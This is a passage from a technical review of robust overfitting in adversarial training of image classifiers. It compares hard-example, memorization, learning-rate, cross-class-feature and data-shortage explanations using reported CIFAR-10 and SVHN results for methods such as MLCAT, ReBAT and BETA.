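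This result brings their view much closer to the hard-example view. Easy images usually reach a small loss well before epoch 100. An image that reaches one only after a hundred epochs and a tenfold cut in the learning rate is not among the easiest and may be among the hardest. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on their 10,000 hardest images began to rise at exactly this point. So at least some of the images that newly reach a small loss are probably hard ones that the network has just memorized. A ranking by average loss gives each image one position for the whole run, so it can't show when the network fits that image.

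Yu and colleagues instead think the attack on these images has become too weak for a network that is now more robust. Later work by some of the same researchers fits this less well. In *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) treated the original images and the perturbations as separate factors, and attributed the decline to features that the network learns from the original images and that don't generalize robustly. *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a thesis from the University of Sydney, combines the later explanation with the earlier claim that "some" small-loss images cause robust overfitting.

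Small-loss images that are easy from the beginning seem to be harmless. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) ranked training images by quality and reported almost no robust overfitting after training on the better half. Removing fewer low-quality images led to more severe robust overfitting, and removing the same number of images at random often left it prominent. If small-loss images did damage merely by being easy, the better half should have been a particularly bad training set.

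### How small is a small loss?

In the method they built on these experiments, Yu and colleagues set the threshold for CIFAR-10 at 1.5. Cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the labeled class, so a loss below 1.5 means

$$p > e^{-1.5}\approx 0.22$$

An image can therefore count as small-loss even if the network misclassifies it. Suppose the network gives a perturbed image of a cat a 30% probability of "cat" and 60% of "dog". The loss of 1.2 is below the threshold, but Lee and colleagues would record an error. If the network made the same mistake throughout training, the image would be among their hardest and would also be small-loss at every epoch.

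For CIFAR-100 the threshold is 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, compared with 1% for random guessing among a hundred classes. Almost any image the network has learned anything about would count as small-loss, so at these settings "small-loss" doesn't mean "easy" in the ordinary sense.

The threshold also affects how we should interpret the removal of large-loss images, which is the best evidence against the hard-example view. If fitting hard images after epoch 100 causes robust overfitting, excluding many of them at epoch 100 should have helped. But the exclusion misses hard images whose loss is already moderate, like the perturbed cat above, and images that start above the threshold may return if learning from other images lowers their loss enough. It most reliably excludes images whose loss stays large to the end. The network never memorizes those images, so they may do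 little harm even on the hard-example view.

### Raising the loss instead of removing the image

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and removing images leaves less of it. Yu and colleagues therefore proposed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps every image but is meant to stop the network from fitting any of them too closely. In each batch, MLCAT attacks the images as usual, raises the loss $\ell_i$ of image $i$ only if it is below $\ell_{\min}$, and then updates the weights.

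One version, loss scaling, multiplies the small loss by whatever factor brings it up to the threshold:

$$\ell_i' = \frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell_i}\,\ell_i$$

The fraction has to stay fixed while the gradient is computed, because otherwise $\ell_i'$ would be the constant $\ell_{\min}$, with a gradient of zero. Yu and colleagues describe the result as a larger learning rate for small-loss images. At $p$ = 0.9, the loss is 0.105, and loss scaling multiplies the gradient by about 14.

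The other version, weight perturbation, attacks the network's weights $\theta$ as well as the images. It finds the direction in which the total loss of the small-loss images rises fastest, and moves the weights that way:

$$v=\gamma\,\frac{\|\theta\|}{\|g\|}\,g\qquad\text{with}\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\sum_{i:\,\ell_i\le\ell_{\min}}\ell_i$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the move relative to the size of the weights. MLCAT then computes the loss on the small-loss images at $\theta+v$ instead of $\theta$. This raises their combined loss but doesn't guarantee that each image's loss reaches the threshold.

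The table shows robust accuracy for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It includes adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a 2020 method that uses all images, whatever their loss, to compute how to change the weights.

| Robust test accuracy (%) | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
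| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| AWP | 55.54 | 54.64 | 49.94 | 49.69 |

Weight perturbation shrinks the decline under AutoAttack from 5.91 points to 0.38, improves the best checkpoint by 2.7 points, and leaves final clean accuracy practically unchanged at about 84.8%. It also reduces the decline on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and with TRADES.

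However, this result can't settle which images cause the decline. AWP doesn't single out small-loss images, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack declines by only 0.25 points. Restricting the perturbation to small-loss images seems to add a little accuracy, but it isn't necessary to prevent the decline. Small-loss images may still be the reason AWP works, since AWP includes them.

Raising losses too far can reduce robust accuracy. Yu and colleagues tried values of $\ell_{\min}$ from 0 to 3. A higher threshold always gave a smaller decline, but above 1.5 robust accuracy fell, and some runs collapsed. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly found that small weight perturbations improved the best robust accuracy and large ones reduced it. A small gap between the best and last checkpoints is therefore not enough to show that a method is good, since a network that never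 becomes very robust has little robustness to lose.

### False robustness under loss scaling

With loss scaling, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint is 56.90% under PGD-20 but only 28.12% under AutoAttack, which is almost 20 points below standard adversarial training. The gap between the two attacks is larger for WRN-34-10 on SVHN, where accuracy is 78.96% under PGD-20 and 34.66% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, loss scaling does worse than standard adversarial training even under PGD-20.

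Yu and colleagues attribute this to a weakness against logit scaling, in which the attacker multiplies all of the network's class scores by a constant before computing the loss. That doesn't change which class has the highest score, but it can change the direction of the attack. Write $z_j$ for the score of class $j$, $p_j$ for its probability, and $y$ for the labeled class. PGD follows the gradient

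$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y)$$

This pushes the image toward every wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose a network gives an image of a cat a probability of 30% for "cat", 20% for "dog" and 6.25% for each of the other eight classes. The easiest way to fool the network is probably to aim for "dog", but "dog" gets only 29% of the weight. The other eight classes share the remaining 71% and pull the attack in other directions. If the attacker multiplies the scores by 10, "dog" gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the attack aims almost entirely at "dog", even though the network is no more or less robust than before.

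Networks with unusually flat predictions can therefore look more robust under PGD than they are. AutoAttack is less prone to this error, partly because one of its PGD versions uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If loss scaling keeps the network from becoming confident, as Yu and colleagues intend, it could easily produce this false robustness.

The same doubt applies to the removal experiments. Once an image's loss is below the threshold, the network stops training on it, so nothing directly pushes the network to become more confident about that image. Yu and colleagues report AutoAttack results for both versions of MLCAT but not for the removals. Even with weight perturbation, part of the gain may not be real, because the best checkpoint improves by 6.2 points under PGD-20 but only 2.7 under AutoAttack.

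The weakness of loss scaling matters even when the method is used only to verify the cause of robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues say they designed it just for that purpose, so the weakness doesn't matter. But a network with 28% robust accuracy is poorly suited to studying a decline from 48% to 42%, so its small gap is little evidence of why ordinary networks get worse.

### Why removal and amplification can have the same effect

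Removing small-loss images gives them no influence on the weights, while loss scaling gives them much more than usual, yet both reduced the decline under PGD. Doubts about false robustness aside, this is puzzling, because loss scaling should have made the decline worse if training on these images did harm in proportion to their influence.

Yu and colleagues also tested the reverse of loss scaling, dividing the small loss by the same factor. Like removal, this reduces the influence of small-loss images, but it did not suppress robust overfitting and made robust accuracy worse. The next table shows the size of the gradient with respect to the labeled class's score under each treatment, with $\ell_{\min}$ = 1.5 and the scaling factor held fixed.

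| Probability of the labeled class | Standard | Removal | Loss scaled up | Loss scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (large-loss) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.42 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.49 | 0.00007 |

Yu and colleagues could reply that the harm comes from fitting small-loss images closely, not from their influence as such. Removing these images keeps the network from fitting them closely. Scaling up their loss might do the same if the steps become so large that the network keeps overshooting. Scaling down their loss lets the network keep fitting them slowly. This reply is coherent, but the overshooting argument is less secure because the larger gradient still points toward a better fit.

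The hard-example view explains the same results more directly. Under standard training, hard images supply most of the gradient. After scaling up, an easy image at $p$ = 0.99 has almost twice the gradient of a hard one at $p$ = 0.20, so the easy images outweigh the hard ones. Scaling down gives hard images an even larger share of the gradient than standard training does, and robust accuracy gets worse. Removal works for a different reason, since it stops the network from fully memorizing a hard image once $p$ exceeds 0.22.

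In both accounts, the harm now occurs when the network goes from roughly fitting an image to fitting it closely. They still differ on whether it matters which image is being fitted.

### Over-memorization

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, looked for this stage in ordinary training as well as adversarial training. Three of them also co-wrote the paper by Yu and colleagues, so theirs isn't a fully independent check. Their central idea is "over-memorization", in which a network suddenly becomes highly confident about certain training images and stays that way even after it stops training on them.

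Lin and colleagues first trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without attacks for 300 epochs. Shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 150, the share of training images with a loss below 0.2 (a probability above 82%) jumped by about 20%. They then removed different groups of these high-confidence images from the rest of training and measured the gap between training and test accuracy.

| High-confidence images removed after epoch 150 | Gap (percentage points) |
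|---|---|
| None | 4.84 |
| All | 4.63 |
| Only those with high confidence before the cut | 5.57 |
| Only those that gained it after the cut | 4.42 |

The pattern matches what Yu and colleagues found in adversarial training. Images the network fitted early are useful, and those it fitted late do slight harm. But the differences are small. Removing all high-confidence images improved the gap by 0.21 points, while test error in those runs had a standard deviation of 0.19 across three random seeds.

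Lin and colleagues also report that the loss on the late-fitted images rose by only 0.01 after those images were removed from training. They take this as a sign of unusually persistent memorization. But the learning rate had just dropped, so the loss may have risen so little partly because the weights were changing slowly.

In adversarial training, the same sudden rise in confidence appeared when robust overfitting began, even on clean images, which PGD training never uses. Lin and colleagues ranked the training images by clean loss and again by loss under attack, and divided each ranking into tenths. The most confident groups in the two rankings overlapped by about 90%, so they used clean loss alone to decide which images to remove, with the same threshold of 1.5 and starting at the learning rate cut. They also tested keeping the high-confidence images but repeatedly distorting them with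 a standard augmentation technique, such as RandAugment, to raise their loss.

| CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy (%) | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.33 | 45.16 | 48.02 | 42.70 |
| Removing high-confidence images | 55.48 | 52.52 | 42.87 | 32.90 |
| RandAugment on all images | 52.73 | 47.84 | 48.39 | 44.27 |
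| Extra RandAugment on high-confidence images | 52.83 | 50.39 | 48.41 | 46.62 |

Removal shrinks the decline in robust accuracy from about 7 points to 3 under PGD-20, but nearly doubles it under AutoAttack, from 5.3 points to 10.0. Yu and colleagues ran a very similar removal experiment, except that they selected images by their loss under attack. The difference between the two attacks suggests that removing small-loss images may keep a weak attack from revealing robust overfitting without ending it. Lin and colleagues found that raising the threshold tended to increase robustness to PGD, and they warn that it could also increase vulnerability to AutoAttack.

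Lin and colleagues suggest that removal throws away useful information. The hard-example view offers a more specific reason. After epoch 100, an adversarially trained network gives the correct class a probability above 22% on most clean training images, so removal leaves mainly images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. If hard images cause robust overfitting, training on those alone should be especially harmful. However, easy images can return to training when the network starts to forget them, and the flat predictions that removal encourages could also explain much of the difference between the attacks.

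The size of the effect also depends on the threshold. When Lin and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with one tied to the losses in the current batch, removal only reduced the PGD-20 decline from 7.17 to 6.26 points.

The augmentation results give more support to the view that confident fitting late in training does damage. Applying extra RandAugment to the high-confidence images raised final AutoAttack accuracy by 2.4 points compared with ordinary RandAugment, without lowering the best checkpoint's accuracy. But augmentation changes the images as well as their losses, so the gain could come from the greater variety of training data.

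Lin and colleagues extended the idea to catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure of training with single-step attacks. Standard single-step training ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. Removing high-confidence images gave 47.09% under PGD-20 and 17.10% under AutoAttack, and extra RandAugment gave 50.10% and 42.53%. The method also worked with another technique, AugMix, on CIFAR-10, but accuracy still ended at 0% on CIFAR-100. Stopping a network from becoming too confident seems to help against several kinds of overfitting, though this doesn't show that they have the same cause.

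### Two remedies for opposite diagnoses

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues proposed temporal ensembling to stop networks from memorizing the labels of high-loss images. The method discourages predictions that are far from the average of the network's earlier ones. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) compared temporal ensembling with MLCAT's weight perturbation on a ResNet-18 and measured how each changed the losses on CIFAR-10 training images.

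Under standard adversarial training, the share of images with a loss below 0.5 (a probability above 0.61 for the labeled class) grew to over 40% after the first learning rate cut. With MLCAT's weight perturbation, the share was 20%, and the network's average probability for the labeled class was about 0.4 at the end of training. Temporal ensembling fell between the two. Both remedies therefore leave fewer images closely fitted, although their designers started from opposite explanations of robust overfitting.

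| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Best | Last | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.04 | 42.64 | 5.40 |
| Temporal ensembling | 49.99 | 48.95 | 1.04 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 50.43 | 49.96 | 0.47 |
| Both | 50.67 | 50.46 | 0.21 |

These runs reproduce the benefit of weight perturbation, but combining it with temporal ensembling adds almost nothing. If the two remedies acted on separate causes, we might expect their effects to add up. But weight perturbation alone leaves a decline of less than half a point, so temporal ensembling had hardly anything left to improve.

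The contrast is clearer on SVHN, where weight perturbation reduced the decline from 5.6 points to 2.4 and temporal ensembling didn't reduce it at all. Hameed and Buesser explain that the network fits SVHN with high confidence in the first few epochs, but temporal ensembling starts only at epoch 90, when the averaged predictions are already overconfident. If this explanation is right, a remedy's success depends on whether it acts before the network fits the images closely, and the SVHN results are not evidence that easy images do more damage than hard ones.

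Hameed and Buesser also added a loss on clean images to each remedy. Clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, while the share of small-loss images grew. Closer fitting again accompanied lower robustness, but the clean loss also changed the training objective, so it could have lowered robustness in other ways. To soften the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, they replaced the clean image in this loss with the first perturbed version that the network misclassifies during the attack, which lies close to a class boundary. With both remedies in place, this raised final clean accuracy from 80.74% to 83.75% and left AutoAttack accuracy at 50.30%.

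### An experiment that would separate the two views

Some images are both hard and newly small-loss, so an experiment has to vary the two properties separately. One could rank the training images by their average loss over several complete runs, then start three new runs that train normally until epoch 100. After that, the first run would permanently drop images from the hardest fifth as soon as their loss fell below the threshold. The second would do the same to an equal number of easier images that also became small-loss after epoch 100, and the third would drop the same number at random. All three would need to be tested with AutoAttack at the best and last checkpoints, because PGD alone can't distinguish a real reduction in robust overfitting from false robustness.

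If hard images are responsible, the first run should show a much smaller decline than the other two. If any image whose loss has newly become small does damage once the attack is too weak for it, the second run should improve about as much as the first. If all three runs improve by a similar amount, that would suggest that the network benefits from fitting fewer images closely, whichever they are.

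## Explanations that blame no particular group of examples

If a network became more robust no matter which images it stopped fitting, the cause of robust overfitting would probably be something that affects all images, such as the learning rate, the loss or the number of images. Researchers have changed each of these without singling out any images, and each change removed most of the decline in robustness. These changes may still have worked by preventing memorization.

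### The learning rate and the attack

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* treats adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which updates the weights, and an attacker, which updates the images. When the researchers trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate of 0.1, robust test accuracy stayed roughly level. Whenever they cut the rate, accuracy immediately began to fall. They argue that smaller steps let the trainer fit the faint patterns an attack adds to an image, which large steps are too coarse to fit.

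Fitting those patterns could make other images easier to attack. A network that learns to call a dog with faint catlike patterns "dog" starts to associate those patterns with dogs, as may have happened with Chengyu Dong and colleagues' fixed set of perturbed images. An attacker can then make the network misclassify a real cat by strengthening patterns that cats already have, which is easier than adding doglike ones.

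To test the first step, the researchers collected perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and ran later checkpoints on them. The later checkpoints classified most of these images correctly with a cut, but fewer than 25% without one.

The second step implies that if attacks often made the model misclassify training dogs as cats before the cut, they should more often make it misclassify test cats as dogs afterward. Across pairs of classes, the correlation between these two kinds of error rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. This is the most specific evidence for the account, because a general loss of robustness wouldn't produce errors in that direction.

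A further test is less convincing. The researchers perturbed test images to fool networks from later in training, and the later the network, the fewer features of the wrong class the epoch-60 network detected in the images. They take this as a sign that attacks on later networks can work without such features. But attacks often transfer poorly between dissimilar networks, and later networks differed more from the epoch-60 network, which could also explain the decline.

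Changing only the size of the cut had a large effect. In the runs below, keeping a running average of the network's weights didn't prevent the decline by itself.

| Learning rate divided by | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) | Clean accuracy, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50.80 | 50.75 | 81.27 |
| 1.5 | 50.81 | 50.58 | 82.39 |
| 4 | 50.38 | 46.95 | 85.38 |
| 10 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 84.94 |

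A smaller cut in the learning rate nearly eliminated the decline in robust accuracy without lowering its peak, but it reduced clean accuracy by a few points. The full method, ReBAT, combines a small cut with a penalty for disagreeing with a weight-averaged copy of the network. Its final robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.22%, slightly above that of the checkpoint selected as best.

Robust overfitting can occur without a sudden cut in the learning rate. Schedules that lowered the rate gradually still produced a severe decline in robust accuracy after epoch 130, which the researchers attribute to the rate eventually becoming small. A small rate could also explain the early decline on SVHN, where Rice and colleagues started with a lower rate. It's harder to explain why Chengyu Dong and colleagues saw robust test error rise in a WRN-28-5 trained at a constant rate. Perhaps a large enough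 network can fit the patterns even with larger steps.

On this account, a strong enough attack should also restore the balance. When the researchers raised the training budget after the cut, the decline under AutoAttack shrank from 6.1 points at 8/255 to 4.8 at 10/255 and 1.1 at 16/255, though final clean accuracy fell to 73.11%. This does not fit easily with the view that perturbations make labels wrong, since larger perturbations should make more of them wrong. That view could still hold if the network no longer fits the wrong labels, but the decline would then depend on memorization as well as label noise.

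This account explains why Lee and colleagues saw accuracy on hard images start to rise at the learning rate cut. The network was still misclassifying those images under attack, so it had the most left to fit on them. The account may also explain why random labels on the 5,000 hardest images did so little extra damage. If the network was already learning false associations from those images, random labels would only have replaced those associations with other false ones. But the account doesn't explain why different networks find the same images hard.

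The explanation behind ReBAT is compatible with memorization, since memorization is its step between the learning-rate cut and the decline in robust test accuracy. At epoch 200, robust accuracy on the training images was over 80% with ordinary adversarial training and only 65% with ReBAT. The gap between robust training and test accuracy was about 35 points with ordinary adversarial training and 9 with ReBAT.

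### Features that several classes share

Another explanation is that the network stops using cross-class features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* defines these as features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. Wheels don't distinguish automobiles from trucks, but they help rule out the other eight classes in CIFAR-10.

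To measure how much a network relies on such features, the researchers split each class score into contributions from the features in the second-to-last layer. Let $g_k$ be the strength of feature $k$ and $W_{ik}$ the weight it has in the score for class $i$. Then

$$A_i=(g_1W_{i1},\dots,g_nW_{in}),\qquad C_{ij}=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\qquad \mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max(C_{ij},0)$$

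They average $A_i$ over the perturbed test images of class $i$. $C_{ij}$ is close to 1 when classes $i$ and $j$ use the same features and close to 0 when they share none. With ten classes, the sum has 90 terms, so the class attribution similarity (CAS) can range from 0 to 90.

In a PreAct ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, CAS rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 47.8%, then fell to 42.5%. CAS also dropped between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with Euclidean budgets, and in a transformer. The drop was negligible at 2/255, where robust overfitting is weak. At 16/255 the network learned fewer shared features to begin with, and CAS fell from 17.5 to 8.4. Robust accuracy fell by 3.2 points, compared with 5.3 at 8/255.

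CAS doesn't determine robustness by itself, however. The final network at 8/255 had a much lower CAS than the one at epoch 10, but it was over 5 points more robust. It had presumably learned more features specific to single classes.

The proposed explanation is that one-hot labels cause the network to lose shared features. Wheels, for example, raise the score for "truck" even when the image shows an automobile. Early in training, using wheels still reduces the loss because they separate automobiles from cats and birds. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by removing the remaining "truck" score, so it comes to rely on features that only automobiles have.

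A simple linear model illustrates the argument. There are three classes, each with a feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. Every feature a class has takes values with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the classes' own features and $w_2$ to the shared ones, and it trains under attacks of size $\epsilon$. Working through the loss shows that training sets $w_2$ to zero when

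$$\epsilon\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)$$

The term $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ appears because the loss depends only on whichever of the two wrong classes the classifier is closer to choosing. A different shared feature separates the image from each wrong class, so the classifier benefits only from the weaker feature.

Dropping the shared features nevertheless makes the model less robust. With $\mu$ = 2, $\sigma$ = 1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.75, training reduces $w_2$ to zero, and the correct class scores higher than a given rival class under attack 69% of the time. With equal weights, it would do so 76% of the time.

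But the model trains on the whole distribution of images rather than a limited sample, so its training and test accuracy are the same. Dropping the shared features lowers both, which isn't overfitting. If a real network discards useful features while its training accuracy keeps rising, it must make up for them on the training images in some other way, most likely by memorizing those images. The researchers accept this, saying that the network also memorizes training images and their perturbed versions.

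Memorization might even come first, since a network that learns details of individual images needs shared features less, which would lower CAS. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* supports an account of this kind. Most test images that lost their robustness between the best and last checkpoints were still classified correctly without an attack. The researchers conclude that the network keeps the useful features but also memorizes noise, which an attacker can exploit. However, correct answers on clean images don't show that the network still uses shared features, so this result doesn't rule out the cross-class account.

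The cross-class account could explain why fitting one image would weaken the network on others, which the hard-example view does not explain. Lee and colleagues found that hard images are mostly animals, and animals share many features. Suppose a photograph of a dog shows little besides fur and four legs. To fit it with complete confidence, the network would have to rely less on fur and legs, which also help it tell cats from ships. Measuring CAS after training with and without the hardest images would test this. The account doesn't explain why a learning rate cut would start the process.

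### An attack that maximizes the wrong quantity

In the linear model, lowering the loss reduced accuracy. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) attributes robust overfitting to a related mismatch between loss and error. Neither the trainer nor the attacker can use gradients to directly optimize whether the network's answer is wrong, so both use cross-entropy instead. This is reasonable for the trainer because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error too. But the attacker tries to raise cross-entropy, and raising an upper bound may not raise the error at all.

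For example, one perturbation of an input to a ten-class network might give the correct class a probability of 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight 10% each. The network still classifies the input correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.21. Another perturbation might give the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%, which causes an error but a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy therefore prefers the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

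Robey and colleagues therefore keep cross-entropy for the trainer and give the attacker a different objective:

$$\max_{j\ne y}\ \max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}\ \big[f_\theta(x+\eta)_j-f_\theta(x+\eta)_y\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(\cdot)_j$ is the score for class $j$, $y$ is the correct class and $\eta$ is the perturbation. The attack, called BETA, searches for a perturbation toward each wrong class separately and keeps the one that raises a wrong class's score furthest above the correct class's score. If the maximization is exact, BETA finds a misclassification whenever one exists within the perturbation budget. Training is much slower because each CIFAR-10 image requires nine attacks, one for each wrong class.

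They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. APGD in the table is one of the attacks that make up AutoAttack.

| Robust test accuracy (%) | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 10 steps | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.85 | 42.31 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| BETA training, 10 steps | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA training, 20 steps | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

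Ten-step BETA training reduced the decline under PGD-10 from 6.8 points to 0.3. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of the wrong attack objective.

The results are less dramatic under APGD, where ordinary PGD training declined by only 1.7 points. APGD should be the stronger attack, but the final PGD-trained network was more accurate under it than under PGD-10, so APGD may have understated the decline. The baseline is also weak, since Yinpeng Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 did about 6 points better under PGD-10 at its best checkpoint. Robey and colleagues didn't report full AutoAttack results for BETA training, so we can't compare it directly with most other remedies.

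Even if the result holds up, the wrong objective can't cause robust overfitting by itself. The mismatch is present from the first epoch, but robust accuracy falls only late in training. The decline also nearly vanishes when researchers use a small budget or cut the learning rate only slightly, even though the mismatch remains. BETA may work simply because a better-aimed attack is harder to fit, as expected under the minimax-game account. In that case, it too would work by limiting memorization.

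The mismatch could be worst on hard images. Networks are often uncertain about them, and cross-entropy then spreads the attack over several wrong classes. The network could learn to resist these badly aimed attacks without becoming robust to better ones. That might explain why fitting hard images adds so little robustness, but not why it would make the network worse on other images.

### Too few images

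Robust learning can require significantly more labeled data than ordinary learning, even in simple mathematical models, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes in its review of earlier theory. If a shortage of data causes robust overfitting, training on more images should eliminate it.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, added images to CIFAR-10 that they generated with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Without generated images, the gap between robust training and test accuracy reached nearly 60 points by the last epoch. The decline in test accuracy shrank as they added images. Beyond 500,000 images, the decline was minor and the best checkpoint came within the last few epochs.

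Robust accuracy under AutoAttack improved too. In their comparison, the best earlier WRN-70-16 trained without generated images scored 57.14%. Theirs scored 65.54% with one million generated images and 70.69% with 50 million, although these networks also trained for longer.

This is, if anything, what the memorization explanation predicts. Adding similar images makes the rest of the dataset more informative about each image, which lowers its memorization value in Feldman's sense. The gap of nearly 60 points without generated images corresponds to an average value of nearly 0.6, which is very high.

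The generated images also reduce repetition. In a 400-epoch run with one million generated images, 30% of the images in each epoch are originals. The network trains on each original about 120 times instead of 400, and on each generated image about 14 times. With 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, it sees each one fewer than twice on average, so it has little opportunity to memorize any of them. The diffusion model learned only from CIFAR-10, so that dataset seems to contain enough information for much better robustness than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

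Theoretical work by Xiao and colleagues, described in *PRBench* (2025), leads to a similar conclusion. It traces part of the gap between training and test performance to the roughness of the loss under attack. Their bound on this gap contains an extra term that grows with the roughness. The argument uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes if one training image changes. This is similar to Feldman's comparison of networks trained with and without an image, and it doesn't require any image to be faulty.

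The results from adding data are harder to reconcile with the idea that a fixed set of bad images causes robust overfitting whatever else is in the dataset, because the network still trains on the original hard images many times. But those images make up a smaller share of each epoch, so the hard-example view can explain the improvement as dilution. Wang and colleagues selected their one million images from five million by keeping the 20% in each class that scored highest with an ordinary classifier, which were probably easier than average. They didn't filter the larger sets, which gave even better robust accuracy, so selection can't fully explain the improvement.

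Lee and colleagues' held-out test could help show whether the hard images are merely rare. One could remove the 5,000 hardest images, train a diffusion model on the other 45,000, and add the images it generates to adversarial training. If the hard images are merely rare, the network should now classify some of them correctly under attack. If it still scores about 0% on them, their difficulty doesn't come from a lack of similar images, at least not of the kind a diffusion model can supply. Training the diffusion model on all 50,000 would invalidate the test, because the model could reproduce the removed images.

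Wang and colleagues trained with TRADES, whose attack doesn't directly target classification error, and lowered the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve. Neither the attack objective nor the falling learning rate caused much of a decline in robust accuracy once the network had plenty of images. Both may matter mainly when the dataset is small enough to memorize.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) build on this approach in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, and call it arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. They found that training on generated images leads a network to low-rank representations, meaning that its internal features vary in relatively few directions. We might expect this of a network that stores fewer details of individual images. When they also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features,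 robust accuracy improved further, but the features this encouraged were not necessarily low-rank, so low rank isn't the only way to improve robustness.

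## What happens when examples are removed or reweighted

If fitting hard images causes robust overfitting, a network that doesn't train on them should keep its robustness. Removing the images tests this more directly than loss curves, which show only that late fitting and the decline in robust accuracy happen together. Experiments need to check both whether robust accuracy still declines late in training and whether its best value rises, because one can improve without the other.

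### Training on easy, random or hard images

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images, the 10,000 hardest, or 10,000 random ones, each set with 1,000 images per class. Under PGD training at 8/255, test accuracy under attack peaked and then declined as usual with the random images, but it didn't decline with the easy ones. With the hard images, it was never clearly better than chance, even with other optimizers and learning rates. Subsets of 20,000 SVHN images gave the same pattern.

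The three subsets were the same size, so neither a shortage of data nor the number of weight updates explains why the easy images caused no decline. But the easiest images of a class look much alike, and a network can probably fit most of them with a few general rules. The result is good evidence that a network overfits less when it has less to memorize, but weaker evidence that hard images damage what the network learns from easy ones.

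The outcome also depends on the attack. With clean images or a single-step attack, training on the hardest images was enough to reach a reasonable test accuracy, which did not decline severely. Lee and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on similar subsets, without balancing the classes, and tested it with the A³ attack.

| Robust test accuracy (%) | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
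| 10,000 easiest images | 62.00 | 51.51 | 39.56 |
| 10,000 hardest images | 22.54 | 9.04 | 8.68 |

With perturbations of up to 8/255, a network trained only on the easiest fifth of the images reaches 39.56% robust accuracy. The same kind of network trained on all 50,000 images still reaches 46.07% after it has overfitted. Training only on the easiest fifth therefore lowers robust accuracy more than the overfitting it prevents.

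Liu and colleagues also enlarged the training set in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest 10,000 images and adding the next easiest 10,000 at each step until it included all 50,000. With early stopping, networks trained on more images were more robust, even though the added images were harder. At the end of training, they were not necessarily more robust. This suggests that leaving out hard images can reduce the decline in robustness but doesn't raise the peak. Liu and colleagues conclude that hard images are still useful and that training needs to handle them differently.

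### Removing the hardest fifth

Lee and colleagues found that the peak rises. In their main removal experiments, they trained a WRN-28-10 on all of CIFAR-10 until epoch 90, ten epochs before the first learning rate cut, and then continued training without some of the images. The table shows the effect of removing 10,000 images.

| Test accuracy (%) | Clean images | A³ attack |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 87.19 | 51.80 |
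| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

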